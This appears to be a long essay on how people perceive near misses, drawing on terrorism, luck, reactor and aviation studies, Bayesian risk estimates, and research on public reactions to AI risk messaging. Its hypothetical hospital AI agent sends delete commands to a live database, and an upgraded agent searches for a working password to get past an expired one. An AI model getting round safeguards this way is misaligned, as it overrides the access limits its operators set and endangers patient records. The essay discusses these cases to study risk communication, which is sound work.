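Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) measured both perceived closeness and perceived future risk in *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, which reports one field study and two laboratory experiments on failed terrorist attacks. As time passed, people saw less risk of similar attacks. They also came to think that the failed attack had been less close to succeeding, and this change partly explained the fall in perceived risk.

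Unless new information has emerged, this decline suggests that perceived closeness depends partly on how vividly people remember the event. If a bomb on a train failed because of a faulty detonator, the passing of six months does not change how close it came to exploding. People would have good reason to revise their judgment if investigators discovered that the bomb was cruder than it first appeared.

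Fading memory could also produce the link between closeness and risk. Someone who remembers the attack less vividly might rate both closeness and risk lower, even if neither affects the other. To show that closeness itself raises perceived risk, researchers would have to vary closeness themselves. They could tell one group that the bomb failed at the last of five steps and another that it failed at the first, then ask both about future attacks.

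Concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly than concern about the specific kind of attack, and further attempts revived it. After a failed train bombing, people might soon stop worrying about trains but remain uneasy about terrorism, and a failed attack on a stadium could renew that unease. Repeated reports of near misses could therefore sustain general concern, even if a single frightening account has only a brief effect.

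Dillon and colleagues also found that people rely on reference points to judge closeness and risk, and have difficulty without them. People who knew about different earlier attempts could judge the same event differently. For example, someone who remembers a bomb that exploded without hurting anyone may think a bomb that never exploded was not very close to causing deaths. Someone who has only heard of plots that police stopped at the planning stage may find the unexploded bomb alarmingly close.

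### What people hear in the word "luck"

Saying that only luck prevented a disaster ought to be alarming, because nobody can count on being lucky again. But calling someone lucky also implies that things went well for them.

Salon (2012) described two of Teigen's examples. In one, participants compared two wheels of fortune, one with six divisions and one with eighteen. Landing on red won, and the chance of red was the same on both wheels. Eighty-five percent thought it luckier to land on red on the wheel with eighteen divisions, where the narrow slices make every win nearly a loss. In the other example, an icicle falls between two boys, and people judge the boy who stood closer to it luckier. Teigen concluded that luck depends on how much better or worse things could have been, and on how close they came to turning out that way.

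Teigen (1998), in *Hazards mean luck*, found the same pattern in people's own lives. Students described dangerous situations they had been in and times they had been careless. They and their peers generally rated these episodes as more lucky than unlucky, and the more dangerous or careless an episode was, the luckier it seemed.

A writer therefore can't easily stress luck without also implying closeness. If readers worry more when told that "only luck" saved the hospital's records, they may be reacting to how nearly the records were lost rather than to the lack of a dependable safeguard. But people can also recognise that they were in great danger and mainly feel fortunate.

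Some people may come away feeling protected. *Flaks og uflaks bare tilfeldigheter* (2011), a Norwegian article on good and bad luck, distinguishes luck as pure chance from luck as a magical force that brings success or failure on purpose. People who believe in such a force may think they can influence it through superstition, or that being lucky is part of who they are. According to the article, these beliefs can foster self-confidence. In one experiment, participants looked at pictures of a spectacular car accident on the edge of a cliff and gave their highest ratings to headlines about luck and higher powers.

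The article suggests that the worse the averted outcome, the more people credit a purposeful force rather than chance. If so, a writer who dwells on the drop below the car could lead some readers to conclude that someone was watching over the driver. But the experiment measured only responses to headlines, and people can like a headline about a miracle without feeling safer on mountain roads.

Other people may barely register the role of luck. In *Individuals' Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time*, a summary of work on terrorism, Dillon-Merrill, Tinsley and Shiffman report that participants largely discounted the near miss and the fact that, without luck, it could have caused casualties. What people read about terrorism probably still affects some of them. In the same project, people who read only the news of an attack felt less able to cope, and were more likely to postpone going to a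 public event, than people who also received a "risk inoculation" message.

### A reactor saved by design, by an expert or by chance

In the most direct test of luck, *Public Response to a Near‐Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario Varying in Causal Attributions*, Cui, Rosoff and John (2018) gave 773 respondents a scenario in which a nuclear reactor loses coolant, the fluid that carries heat away from its fuel. Versions of the scenario differed in what caused the accident (a software failure, a cyber terrorist attack or an earthquake), what halted it (a fail-safe design, an individual expert or a chance coincidence), and whether the risk of a future radiation leak was certain or uncertain afterwards.

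Each respondent received one of the 18 combinations, so about 258 people read each of the three endings. Comparing the coincidence ending with the fail-safe design ending nearly isolates the effect of luck, because both accidents stop before becoming disasters. The researchers measured negative emotion, perceived risk and intentions to avoid the hazard over three phases of the accident.

All three measures were higher when an external cause such as an earthquake started the accident than when an internal cause such as a software failure did. They were also higher when the future impact on people and the environment remained uncertain. Cui and colleagues do not report in their abstract whether what halted the accident affected these measures.

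That omission makes a large, simple effect on perceived risk less likely, because researchers usually put their clearest findings in an abstract, but it doesn't show that there was no effect. With about 258 people per ending, a standard comparison of two endings would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider small. It could easily have missed a smaller effect, or one that appeared only in some combinations, such as when an earthquake had started the accident.

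If the ending did matter little, that may be because each ending can both reassure and worry readers. A fail-safe design that works is reassuring, but it also means that the plant reached the point of needing it. An expert's intervention may impress readers, but it may also make them wonder who will be on duty next time. A coincidence gives readers no reason to trust the plant, but it can also feel like good fortune.

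Another possibility is that people made up their minds early. Their emotions, perceived risk and intentions were highly stable from one phase to the next, so the ending might have come too late to change them. But uncertainty about a future leak still made a difference, even though it arises only after the accident has stopped. A simpler explanation may be that people care more about whether a reactor is still dangerous than about why it stopped being dangerous.

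That would be understandable for someone living nearby, but it would overlook that, other things being equal, a plant that needed a coincidence is less safe than one whose fail-safe design worked. The endings therefore differ in their facts as well as their wording, so even a confirmed null result wouldn't show that the *word* "lucky" has no influence. All 18 versions also included a near miss, so the study has no control condition.

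The study offers somewhat better evidence that near misses influence people through their feelings. Negative emotion predicted perceived risk, and both predicted the intention to avoid the hazard. An account that mentions luck without making readers uneasy might therefore do little to raise their perceived risk. However, the researchers measured these emotions rather than inducing them, so the emotions may not have caused the differences in perceived risk.

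### People who habitually see warnings

Stressing luck could also have strong effects that cancel out. After reading about the coincidence, half of the readers might see a plant without working safeguards and rate the risk ten points higher, while the other half might see a plant that survived and rate it ten points lower. The average would then stay the same.

Readers' own leanings give some reason to take this possibility seriously. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures these leanings, the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale. Richard John, who worked on the reactor experiment, helped to develop it. The researchers compared people's scores on the scale with their scores for risk taking and for locus of control, which is how far people believe they control what happens to them, to check that the scale wasn't measuring one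 of those traits under a new name. This matters because someone who believes that people make their own luck might find almost any escape reassuring.

The evidence that this is a lasting habit is still thin. The researchers recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and tested the scale's predictions on a scenario rather than a real event. People who have just said they treat near misses as warnings may also feel some pressure to answer consistently when they read about one. The evidence would be stronger if people gave similar answers months apart and if their scores predicted their reactions to real events across several hazards.

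A useful next experiment would give people the scale some weeks before assigning them one of the three reactor endings. If only those with vulnerable tendencies perceived more risk after the coincidence than after the fail-safe design, stressing luck would mainly alarm readers already inclined to see near misses as warnings. It would have much less effect on the people safety campaigners most want to reach.

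## How much should a near miss change an estimate of the risk?

What a reader should conclude from a near miss depends on what they already knew about the hazard, especially how often incidents of that kind end in disaster. Two readers can therefore reasonably disagree, one taking it as a warning and the other as reassurance.

Sandman (2014) uses this point to explain why near misses alarm safety professionals more than they alarm most people. A safety professional knows at least roughly how many near misses a dangerous practice produces for each accident, and believes the number is small. If tanks of some type explode once for every nine times they nearly do, a plant's risk roughly triples when its near misses rise from two a year to six. Most workers don't know the ratio, so for them each near miss is evidence about it. After a tank has "almost" exploded hundreds of times without exploding,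 a worker may reasonably conclude that it was never very close.

Sandman admits he hasn't found a study testing whether this is why professionals see near misses differently. The argument about how people *should* reason doesn't depend on that explanation, but it does depend on the professional's ratio being right. *Gains Getting Near Misses Reported*, a paper on the chemical industry, gives a ratio of about 100 near misses per accident, which implies a conditional probability of disaster of about 1%. Another version of the paper, *Get Near Misses Reported*, adds that simpler processes have fewer near misses per accident, because fewer things have to go wrong before someone is hurt. A professional who applies a complicated plant's ratio to a simple one would underestimate how dangerous each near miss is.

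### A worked example

A formula makes the argument easier to check:

disaster rate = incident rate × conditional probability of disaster

In the hospital example, the incident rate is how many times a year an agent sends a delete command to the live database. A harmless incident suggests that the incident rate is higher than the engineers thought and that the conditional probability of an incident ending badly is lower. Dillon writes that people can take a near miss as evidence either that a threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. In the formula, a near miss is some evidence for both.

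Suppose the engineers start by expecting one incident a year, with a 1 in 10 chance that any incident ends in disaster. Their starting estimate, or prior, is 0.10 disasters a year. They also have to decide how firmly to hold these beliefs. A Gamma(1, 1 year) distribution for the incident rate carries as much weight as one year of observation with one incident, and a Beta(1, 9) distribution for the chance that an incident ends in disaster carries as much as ten past incidents, one of which was a disaster.

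After a year with *n* incidents, all harmless, the expected incident rate is (1 + *n*)/2 and the expected conditional probability is 1/(10 + *n*). The engineers can multiply these averages because the model treats the frequency and danger of incidents as independent. The last column of the table is for an engineer who already knows that the conditional probability is exactly 0.1.

| What happened during the year | Expected incidents per year | Expected conditional probability | Disasters per year | Disasters per year if the conditional probability is known |
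|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the prior) | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| No incidents | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One harmless incident | 1.0 | 0.091 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Five harmless incidents | 3.0 | 0.067 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

After one harmless incident, the engineers' estimate is 0.09. This is slightly lower than their initial 0.10 but nearly twice the 0.05 they would have reached after a year without incidents, so whether the near miss is reassuring or alarming depends on which baseline they use.

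It also helps to consider the incident and its outcome separately. At the end of the year, an engineer who believes there were no incidents should estimate the risk at 0.05. Learning that there was one should raise the estimate to 0.10, and learning that it did no harm should lower it only to 0.09, so most of the increase remains.

This result depends on the engineers knowing more about the conditional probability (ten incidents' worth) than about the incident rate (one incident's worth). If their knowledge of the conditional probability were also worth only one incident, with the same average of 0.1, the estimate after a year would be 0.05 whether they had seen no incidents, one or five. If they knew even less about it, more harmless incidents would lower the estimated disaster rate. Harmless incidents also lower the estimate for someone who already knows how often incidents occur. Coastal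 homeowners with long storm records may come close to knowing this.

*Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* (Grilo, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar mathematics to years that contain either a near miss or a catastrophe. If such a year has either a 50% or a 5% chance of being catastrophic, a run of 20 near-miss years is about 375,000 times as likely under the 5% hypothesis. Grilo points out that if the misses had been that close, a catastrophe should have happened before there were many of them. But the overall probability of catastrophe still tends to rise with the number of near misses, because dangerous years turn out to be common.

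In the hospital example, the estimate after one year of observation can never rise above 0.5 disasters a year, however many harmless incidents there are. If an engineer claims to know that the conditional probability is 0.1, the estimate can rise without limit, but the claim eventually stops being believable as harmless incidents accumulate. If 0.1 were right, the chance of 100 harmless incidents in a row would be about 1 in 38,000.

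A run of near misses does not make a disaster "overdue". Sandman warns that safety professionals are prone to this belief, a version of the gambler's fallacy. In the model, near misses raise the estimate because they show how often incidents happen, but the sixth incident is no more likely to end in disaster than the first.

### Is it a mistake to feel reassured?

Tinsley and colleagues write that people who interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of later hazards. Dillon and colleagues also call the lower perception of risk inappropriate "from a normative perspective", that is, judged by how people ought to reason.

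The direction of the change doesn't establish this. People in the control condition haven't learned that there were no near misses, so they are more like the engineers at 0.10 than those at 0.05. Starting from 0.10, a small drop after a harmless near miss is correct. A drop is also correct for someone deciding whether to evacuate tonight. The incident has already begun, so only the conditional probability matters, and three earlier storms that did no damage would lower it from 0.10 to about 0.08.

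The size of the change could still be a mistake. In the example, one harmless incident lowers the conditional probability by about 9%. The same incident would halve that probability for someone whose prior was worth one incident, and lower it by about 1% for someone whose prior was worth a hundred. It's hard to say how much reassurance is too much without knowing how much participants knew beforehand.

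The researchers do have better evidence than the direction of the effect. In their evacuation study, near-miss information mattered even when people knew the stated odds of damage, so they had less to learn from an earlier escape. Dillon and Tinsley also considered whether Bayesian updating (revising a probability in line with new evidence) explained their 2008 results, but participants' probability estimates had not necessarily fallen. If the estimates stayed the same, participants weren't reasoning like the worker in Sandman's argument, who worries less *because* the probability looks lower. This isn't conclusive, because participants may have just repeated the failure data in front of them when asked for a probability. "Illegitimately" seems a fair description of what probably happened in these experiments, but too strong as a rule about near misses.

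### Fifteen thousand close encounters

The disaster rate can also be high when the conditional probability of disaster, given a near miss, is low. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. According to Michigan Public (2025), National Transportation Safety Board investigators then counted 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial planes and helicopters at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial operations. In 85 of these events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

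None of the 15,214 events was a collision. If they were independent, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the chance of a collision in any one event was below about 1 in 5,000. There were nearly 4,700 events a year, so the record was compatible with almost one collision a year.

Counting only the 85 closest events gives the same ceiling. They are rarer, but 85 escapes leave room for a higher risk of collision in each one. For this calculation, the thousands of harmless encounters were no better evidence of safety than 39 months without a collision. The ceiling is an upper limit, not a best guess, and a longer history without collisions would lower it.

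Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the safety board, criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for failing to recognise the risk, FlightGlobal reported. Sandman's warning about hindsight applies here, because judging fairly what the counts should have meant would require comparing them with counts at airports that had no collision. But the case against the FAA doesn't rest on counts alone. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the board found that the FAA had failed to act on repeated warnings and that a helicopter route was too close to a runway approach path, a flaw that can be recognised without calculating a conditional probability.

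The number of reported incidents can also change when the danger doesn't. Homendy said the data came from a voluntary reporting system. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, cautions that the number of voluntary reports depends on people's incentives to report and is not a reliable measure of safety. If the hospital promised not to punish staff for reporting and the count rose from one incident to five, the engineers' estimate would rise from 0.09 to 0.20 even if the agent was behaving as before.

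Underreporting also distorts estimates of the probability that an incident ends in an accident. *Gains Getting Near Misses Reported* notes that many companies record fewer than one near miss per accident. A company that relied on its own records would conclude that more than half of its incidents ended in accidents, when the paper's ratio implies about 1%.

### Luck and safeguards are factual claims

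The counting model treats all harmless incidents alike, but they can be harmless for different reasons. "Luck prevented it" and "a safeguard prevented it" are different claims about why no harm occurred, and either can be false.

US aviation statistics separate near collisions avoided by chance from those avoided by a pilot's action. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2012) calls the first kind "critical" and the second "potential", meaning that the aircraft would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted. Pilots reported 180 critical and 423 potential cases in 1985, compared with 14 and 75 in 2005.

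Some of this decline could reflect less reporting, because the FAA can take action against pilots based on their own reports, as Tamuz points out. The categories also mix cause with distance. A separation of less than 100 feet counts as critical, so it's unclear how to classify an event in which a pilot swerves and misses by 80 feet. Still, the table shows that an agency can record the part luck played in an event.

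The cause of a near miss matters most for predicting the next incident. If the hospital's passwords lapse every 90 days and staff renew them within a day, only about one delete command in 90 will run into an expired password, so the next one will very probably reach the records. If the agent's account had instead never had permission to delete live records, the next command would almost certainly fail too. The counting model lowers the conditional probability from 0.10 to 0.09 in both cases. Knowing the cause should move the engineers' estimate much further, up in the first case and down in the second.

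A near miss can be evidence of a higher risk even though a safeguard worked, for example if three checks should have stopped a command and only the last one did. Tamuz notes that redundant layers of protection can obscure signs of danger, and gives an example in which the protection was pilots' skill. Reports to a confidential aviation safety system described experienced pilots almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, although they were following at the prescribed distance. The pilots recovered, but their reports were evidence that the prescribed distance was too short. The information did not reach the right decision makers at the FAA, which took no corrective action until after several accidents. Even a few such reports would have been a good reason to review the rule, whatever the ratio of near misses to accidents.

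*The fair reward problem* (2019), a paper on judging performance when luck affects results, argues that recording only whether an accident happened throws away information. It describes an approach to nuclear safety that assigns each event a conditional probability of an accident. If four incidents each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and a fifth had a 1 in 2 chance, a tally would show five near misses, while the probabilities would add up to about 0.5 expected disasters. The paper warns that leaving severe events unpenalised when luck prevented an accident breeds overconfidence. However, someone has to estimate these probabilities, and a bad estimate could be more misleading than the tally.

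### When the hazard changes between incidents

The calculations so far assume that the next incident will resemble the earlier ones, but it may not. In Sandman's example, nurses often see breaches of infection-control rules that infect nobody, and may conclude that breaking the rules carries little risk. That conclusion could be accurate for the diseases they usually encounter but dangerous when a patient arrives with Ebola.

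*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) points out that people normally redesign or update a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. The remaining data contain no catastrophes, so confidence in the robot keeps growing. As a precaution, the paper recommends *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which an assessor considers every prior consistent with what they are willing to assert and accepts the least favourable result.

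The method can be very strict. An assessor might say only that they are 90% sure the conditional probability is at most 1%. No number of harmless incidents would then be guaranteed to make them surer, because the other 10% of their belief might be in values barely above 1%, which predict harmless incidents almost equally well. To learn more from the record, they would have to state more about their beliefs before seeing it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier work that applied such methods when a new system replaces an old one or an existing system moves to a new environment.

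Replacing one AI model with another raises the same difficulty. Imagine that the hospital has seen five harmless incidents in a year, which gives an estimate of 0.20 disasters a year, and then upgrades the model that runs its agent. The new model misreads instructions half as often, so the incident rate falls from 3 to 1.5 a year. But when it meets an expired password, it sometimes looks for one that works, and the probability that an incident becomes a disaster rises from 0.067 to 0.4. The disaster rate triples to 0.6 a year, even though the hospital sees fewer incidents.

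One response is to give old incidents less weight. If the engineers counted the five incidents as one, their estimate of the conditional probability would be 0.09 instead of 0.07. However, this can only bring the estimate back toward their original 0.10. If the new model is more dangerous than they ever thought the old one was, they would have to learn that from tests or from the new model's own behaviour.

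Knowing why earlier incidents were harmless helps here too. If the agent's account has no permission to delete records, that protection may well survive the upgrade, though the engineers would need to check that the new model can't get around it. If the incidents were harmless because the old agent gave up whenever the database refused a command, the new one may keep trying.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes starting with a base rate of harm for the type of system, such as medical imaging or algorithmic trading, and refining the estimate as a particular deployment accumulates incident data. This is reasonable if the system stays much the same. If a hospital replaces its imaging model every few months, its incident data may go out of date before there is enough to be useful.

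The risk can also fall after a near miss, because a near miss often prompts an organisation to fix the problem. If the hospital takes away the agent's access to the live database after the fifth incident, an estimate of 0.20 disasters a year will be far too high.

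## Do the findings carry over to AI?

No published experiment seems to have given people different accounts of an AI system that nearly caused a disaster and compared their responses. Researchers have tested accounts of near misses involving hurricanes, oil rigs, bombs and reactors, and they have separately tested messages about the dangers of AI. Any answer therefore has to rest on this related evidence and on how AI incidents differ from storms.

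On that evidence, the finding most likely to carry over is that adding facts about danger changes what readers believe. The finding least likely to carry over is that people who hear of a harmless near miss take fewer precautions than people who hear nothing. Coastal homeowners already know that hurricanes happen, so they mainly learn from a near miss that damage was avoided. Many readers of a story about an AI near miss learn for the first time that an AI agent can do what the story describes.

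### Warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risk, here meaning the risk that AI escapes human control with catastrophic results. Others read about AI's present-day harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

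The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present-day harms did not consistently fall, and participants still rated those harms as more likely than existential ones.

Because the control group read nothing, the result shows that the headlines raised concern above people's usual level. The near-miss experiments didn't clearly show such a rise, even for vulnerable near misses. But the headlines were warnings, and unlike accounts of near misses, they didn't include an escape, which seems to be what reassures people. So the headline experiments show that a text can raise perceived AI risk, but not that a text about a near miss would.

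In the capability question, Hoes and Gilardi also asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and they acknowledge that this wording may have mixed likelihood with impact. A reader could decide that an AI agent is *able* to destroy a hospital's records without thinking that this is any more likely to happen next year.

Longer texts may have larger effects. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave some Americans a single sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who didn't. In a May 2024 survey experiment, 877 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, and 1,330 read only a brief definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and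 made people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other parts of daily life 0.80 points more negative.

The article made many separate claims, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. The researchers also dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which removed hasty readers from the article groups but not from the control group. Still, that alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

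Messages that raise concern don't necessarily get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

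This method ranks messages against each other without a control condition, so it doesn't show how many people any message would persuade. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered its theme's average score. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

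Accounts of contained AI incidents may still persuade people, because the averted outcome need not be human extinction. "Almost erased 40,000 patient records" is about as concrete as a warning about jobs. If people respond best to concrete harms, naming a specific averted outcome should be more persuasive than referring vaguely to catastrophe, but the message test compared themes and didn't examine near misses.

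Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, used material closer to real incidents. They wrote 24 scenarios, many based on publicly reported failures, and gave each of 960 Americans one. About half the participants read only how someone was using a chatbot, for example to find a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. The rest also read what went wrong. In this example, the chatbot suggested a recipe containing nuts and gave no warning. The story stops before anyone eats, so participants had to imagine the worse outcome themselves.

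Within a scenario, people tended to name the same risks whether or not they had read about the failure. This suggests that readers work out what could go wrong largely from the setting. A report that mentions a hospital may lead them to imagine harmed patients even if it doesn't mention any.

However, each version of each scenario had only about 20 participants. The two groups also answered different questions about likelihood, since one rated a failure they had imagined and the other rated the failure they had read about. The survey therefore can't show whether reading about an AI failure makes it seem more likely.

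### When the event itself is news

The formula from the previous section multiplies how often incidents happen by the chance that an incident ends in disaster. This helps explain why an AI near miss could reasonably alarm people even though a near miss from a storm would reassure them.

A homeowner who already knows how often storms come close learns little about their frequency from one more storm. If that storm does no harm, the homeowner should slightly lower their estimate of the risk.

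Now suppose a newspaper reader expects an AI agent at the local hospital to send a delete command to the live database about once every ten years. The reader has hardly thought about it, so this belief carries as much weight as one year of observation. The reader also believes each incident has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in disaster, and this belief carries as much weight as ten past incidents. On learning that one incident happened this year and did no harm, the reader should raise the expected incident rate from 0.1 to 0.55 a year but lower the chance that an incident ends in disaster only to 0.09. The expected number of disasters therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.05 a year.

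Even if the reader's belief about the chance of disaster carried only as much weight as one past incident, the estimate would nearly triple. So the first reports of a new kind of AI incident could raise perceived risk above its level in the control condition, even when they are framed as resilience. Real readers may not respond this way, but the hurricane experiments do little to rule it out, because their participants already knew that hurricanes happen.

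Unfamiliarity probably also makes readers depend more on the writer. In the research on failed terrorist attacks, people found it hard to judge how close an attack came to succeeding when they had no earlier attacks to compare it with. Readers have few earlier AI incidents to compare a new one with, and *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) found that the public did not have a good grasp of what AI is or how it works. A reader who doesn't know what a database permission is can't tell whether one safeguard or five stood between the agent and the records. "Almost" and "contained" may both affect such a reader more than similar words affect someone who has lived through ten hurricane seasons.

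A vulnerability framing may be less effective for the worst averted outcomes because they have no precedent. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people find it hard to engage with dangers nobody has experienced. They contrast AI takeover with nuclear war, which the 1983 film *The Day After* depicted for an audience that knew about Hiroshima and included many people who remembered bombed cities. Their argument applies less well to lost hospital records, because most people have lost a file or dealt with an office whose computers were down.

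### Nothing to board up

Most people who read about the hospital's agent can't take a protective step comparable to evacuating or buying insurance, so a framing would have to change their opinion about policy instead.

Policy opinions may be harder to change. In the May 2024 experiment, the article on AI's risks changed people's expectations by 0.80 points but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The questions differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, and support for regulation may already have been too high to rise much. But the gap suggests a framing could noticeably raise perceived risk while barely changing what people want the government to do.

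There is also some reason to expect the opposite, because a private remedy can reduce support for a public one. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a lot about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. People who can't protect themselves may be more willing to support a rule that protects everyone, or they may stop listening. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people dismiss reminders of their own death to avoid anxiety, although they couldn't tell from their message test whether this was why messages about existential risk did badly.

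The evidence from NASA and the airlines is probably a better guide than any survey of the public to how people who run AI systems, such as the hospital's managers, will judge harmless incidents. It suggests they will tend to count such an incident as a success unless it shows obvious signs of danger.

### A system that seems to have intentions

Readers may think that an AI agent that has been stopped will look for another way to cause harm, which a storm that misses a city doesn't do. In the reactor experiment, people perceived more risk when an outside cause, such as an earthquake or a cyberattack, started the accident than when a software failure did. An AI agent is software, but describing it as having goals may make it seem more like an attacker, which would raise perceived risk.

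Human-like wording does not seem to be enough to do this. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave most of their 815 American participants seven or eight pages about AI and compared two versions of the same articles. For instance, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers asked about 13 outcomes, including whether humans might lose control of AI, who is responsible when AI causes harm, and how well safety testing works. Across the articles on language models and recommendation systems combined, the evidence favoured little or no difference on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

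This is unusually good evidence about rewording, because the researchers kept the substance of the articles the same. It is also a reason not to assume that a few words in an incident report have large effects. But the articles were neutral explainers, so the result may not carry over to incident reports. "The model thinks" is milder than "the agent tried to escape", and readers who see phrases like the first every day may no longer notice them.

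Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The drop in confidence is harder to interpret because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in a fixed order. The evidence on loss of control was inconclusive, which is a little surprising because the articles described disasters on the scale of nuclear war. Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may be more sensitive to the substance of a text than to human-like language, which fits the pattern in the near-miss experiments.

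A German study, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, found a larger role for wording. Its 862 participants read a news-style article about AI as a source of scientific information. They trusted AI more when the article stressed progress rather than risk, and also when it used machine-like rather than human-like wording. Trust in a source differs from perceived danger, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

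An agent's apparent intentions can also be part of the facts. If the agent finds that its password has expired and searches the hospital's files for one that works, a reporter can make readers uneasy without using human-like language. Readers would have good reason to worry, because an agent that looks for a way around one safeguard may get around the next.

Human-like wording might also change whom readers blame. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), such wording can obscure the human decisions behind a system. For example, "The agent decided to delete the records" leaves out that someone at the hospital gave it a password to the live database. Hou and colleagues found little sign of this effect on blame when they asked who was responsible for harm, though again they didn't use incident reports. According to the review, the causal role of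 human-like framing needs more research.

### Developers who report on themselves

In most of the near-miss experiments, the researchers supplied the facts and participants had no particular reason to doubt them. A weather service also gains nothing by making a hurricane sound mild. But the company that built an AI agent has an obvious interest in how people describe the agent's failures, and it is often the only party with the records.

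A resilience framing should be less effective when it comes from a developer that readers distrust. Told that "our safeguards contained the incident," they may wonder what the company left out. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% believed that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% believed that they do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that Americans' perceptions of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more common in everyday life.

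The effect is less clear when a developer uses a vulnerability framing. People often believe an admission that seems to go against the speaker's interest, so "we were lucky" could be more alarming from the developer than from its critics. But some readers will suspect the developer is advertising how powerful its product is, or asking for rules that would burden its competitors.

These attitudes may change as the politics of AI changes. *AI Topline 1* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, found that AI was not a polarised issue, although trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. If AI becomes polarised, readers may judge an account of an incident mainly by whose side the speaker is on, and the difference between "almost" and "contained" would matter less.

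### One incident after another

Hurricane near misses usually come months or years apart, while several AI incidents became public within a few months in 2026. Earlier research suggests that repeated near misses can have opposite effects. Repeated escapes from storms may teach people that storms do little damage, but further attempted terrorist attacks revived people's general concern about terrorism.

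AI incidents may be more like the terrorist attacks than the storms, because each one can involve a different system and a different failure. A reader can't easily conclude that a danger is familiar and harmless when last month's incident involved a hospital and this month's involves a bank. If the same kind of agent kept making the same harmless mistake, the storm pattern would be more likely.

A little evidence suggests that people judge a run of AI errors more harshly than the errors taken singly. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes experiments in which participants rated an AI system that looks for people near railway tracks. Average ratings were about 95 when the system made no errors and about 65 when it plausibly missed someone. When the system made errors, participants rated a whole sequence of images worse than the individual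 images. But they rated the system's performance, not how dangerous it was, and a few images in a row are not much like several news stories over a summer.

The recent run of incidents also affects what an experiment can measure. Hoes and Gilardi collected their data in 2024, Li and colleagues and Trippenbach and colleagues in the second half of 2025, and Hou and colleagues between January and May 2026. Participants in a new experiment may already have read about several real incidents. Even a control group that is given nothing to read may therefore have near misses in mind, and the effect of one more account would then look smaller than it would have in 2024.

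### Failures that testers provoke

Researchers can't set off a hurricane to study it, but AI developers and outside researchers regularly try to make AI systems misbehave. A failure that stays inside a test isn't a near miss, and readers who understand this should find it less alarming than the same behaviour in a working hospital. If an agent deletes made-up records 3 times in 10 during a test, the result shows how it behaves under those conditions, but not how often they would occur in a hospital.

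Readers may not make this distinction, especially if a headline doesn't mention the test. Reports of provoked failures would then raise perceived risk for partly mistaken reasons. Someone who learns that the testers provoked the failure may make the opposite mistake and dismiss it altogether, even though the agent would do the same thing if a hospital made the same error by accident.

A test also makes a resilience framing easy to write, because the developer can say that it found the problem before any patient was at risk. That claim may not reassure people who are already worried. Participants in Hou and colleagues' study seemed to lose confidence in safety testing after reading about AI's dangers. The claim is likely to backfire when a test breaks out of its limits and affects outsiders, because the testing itself created the danger.

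### Why polls can't isolate framing

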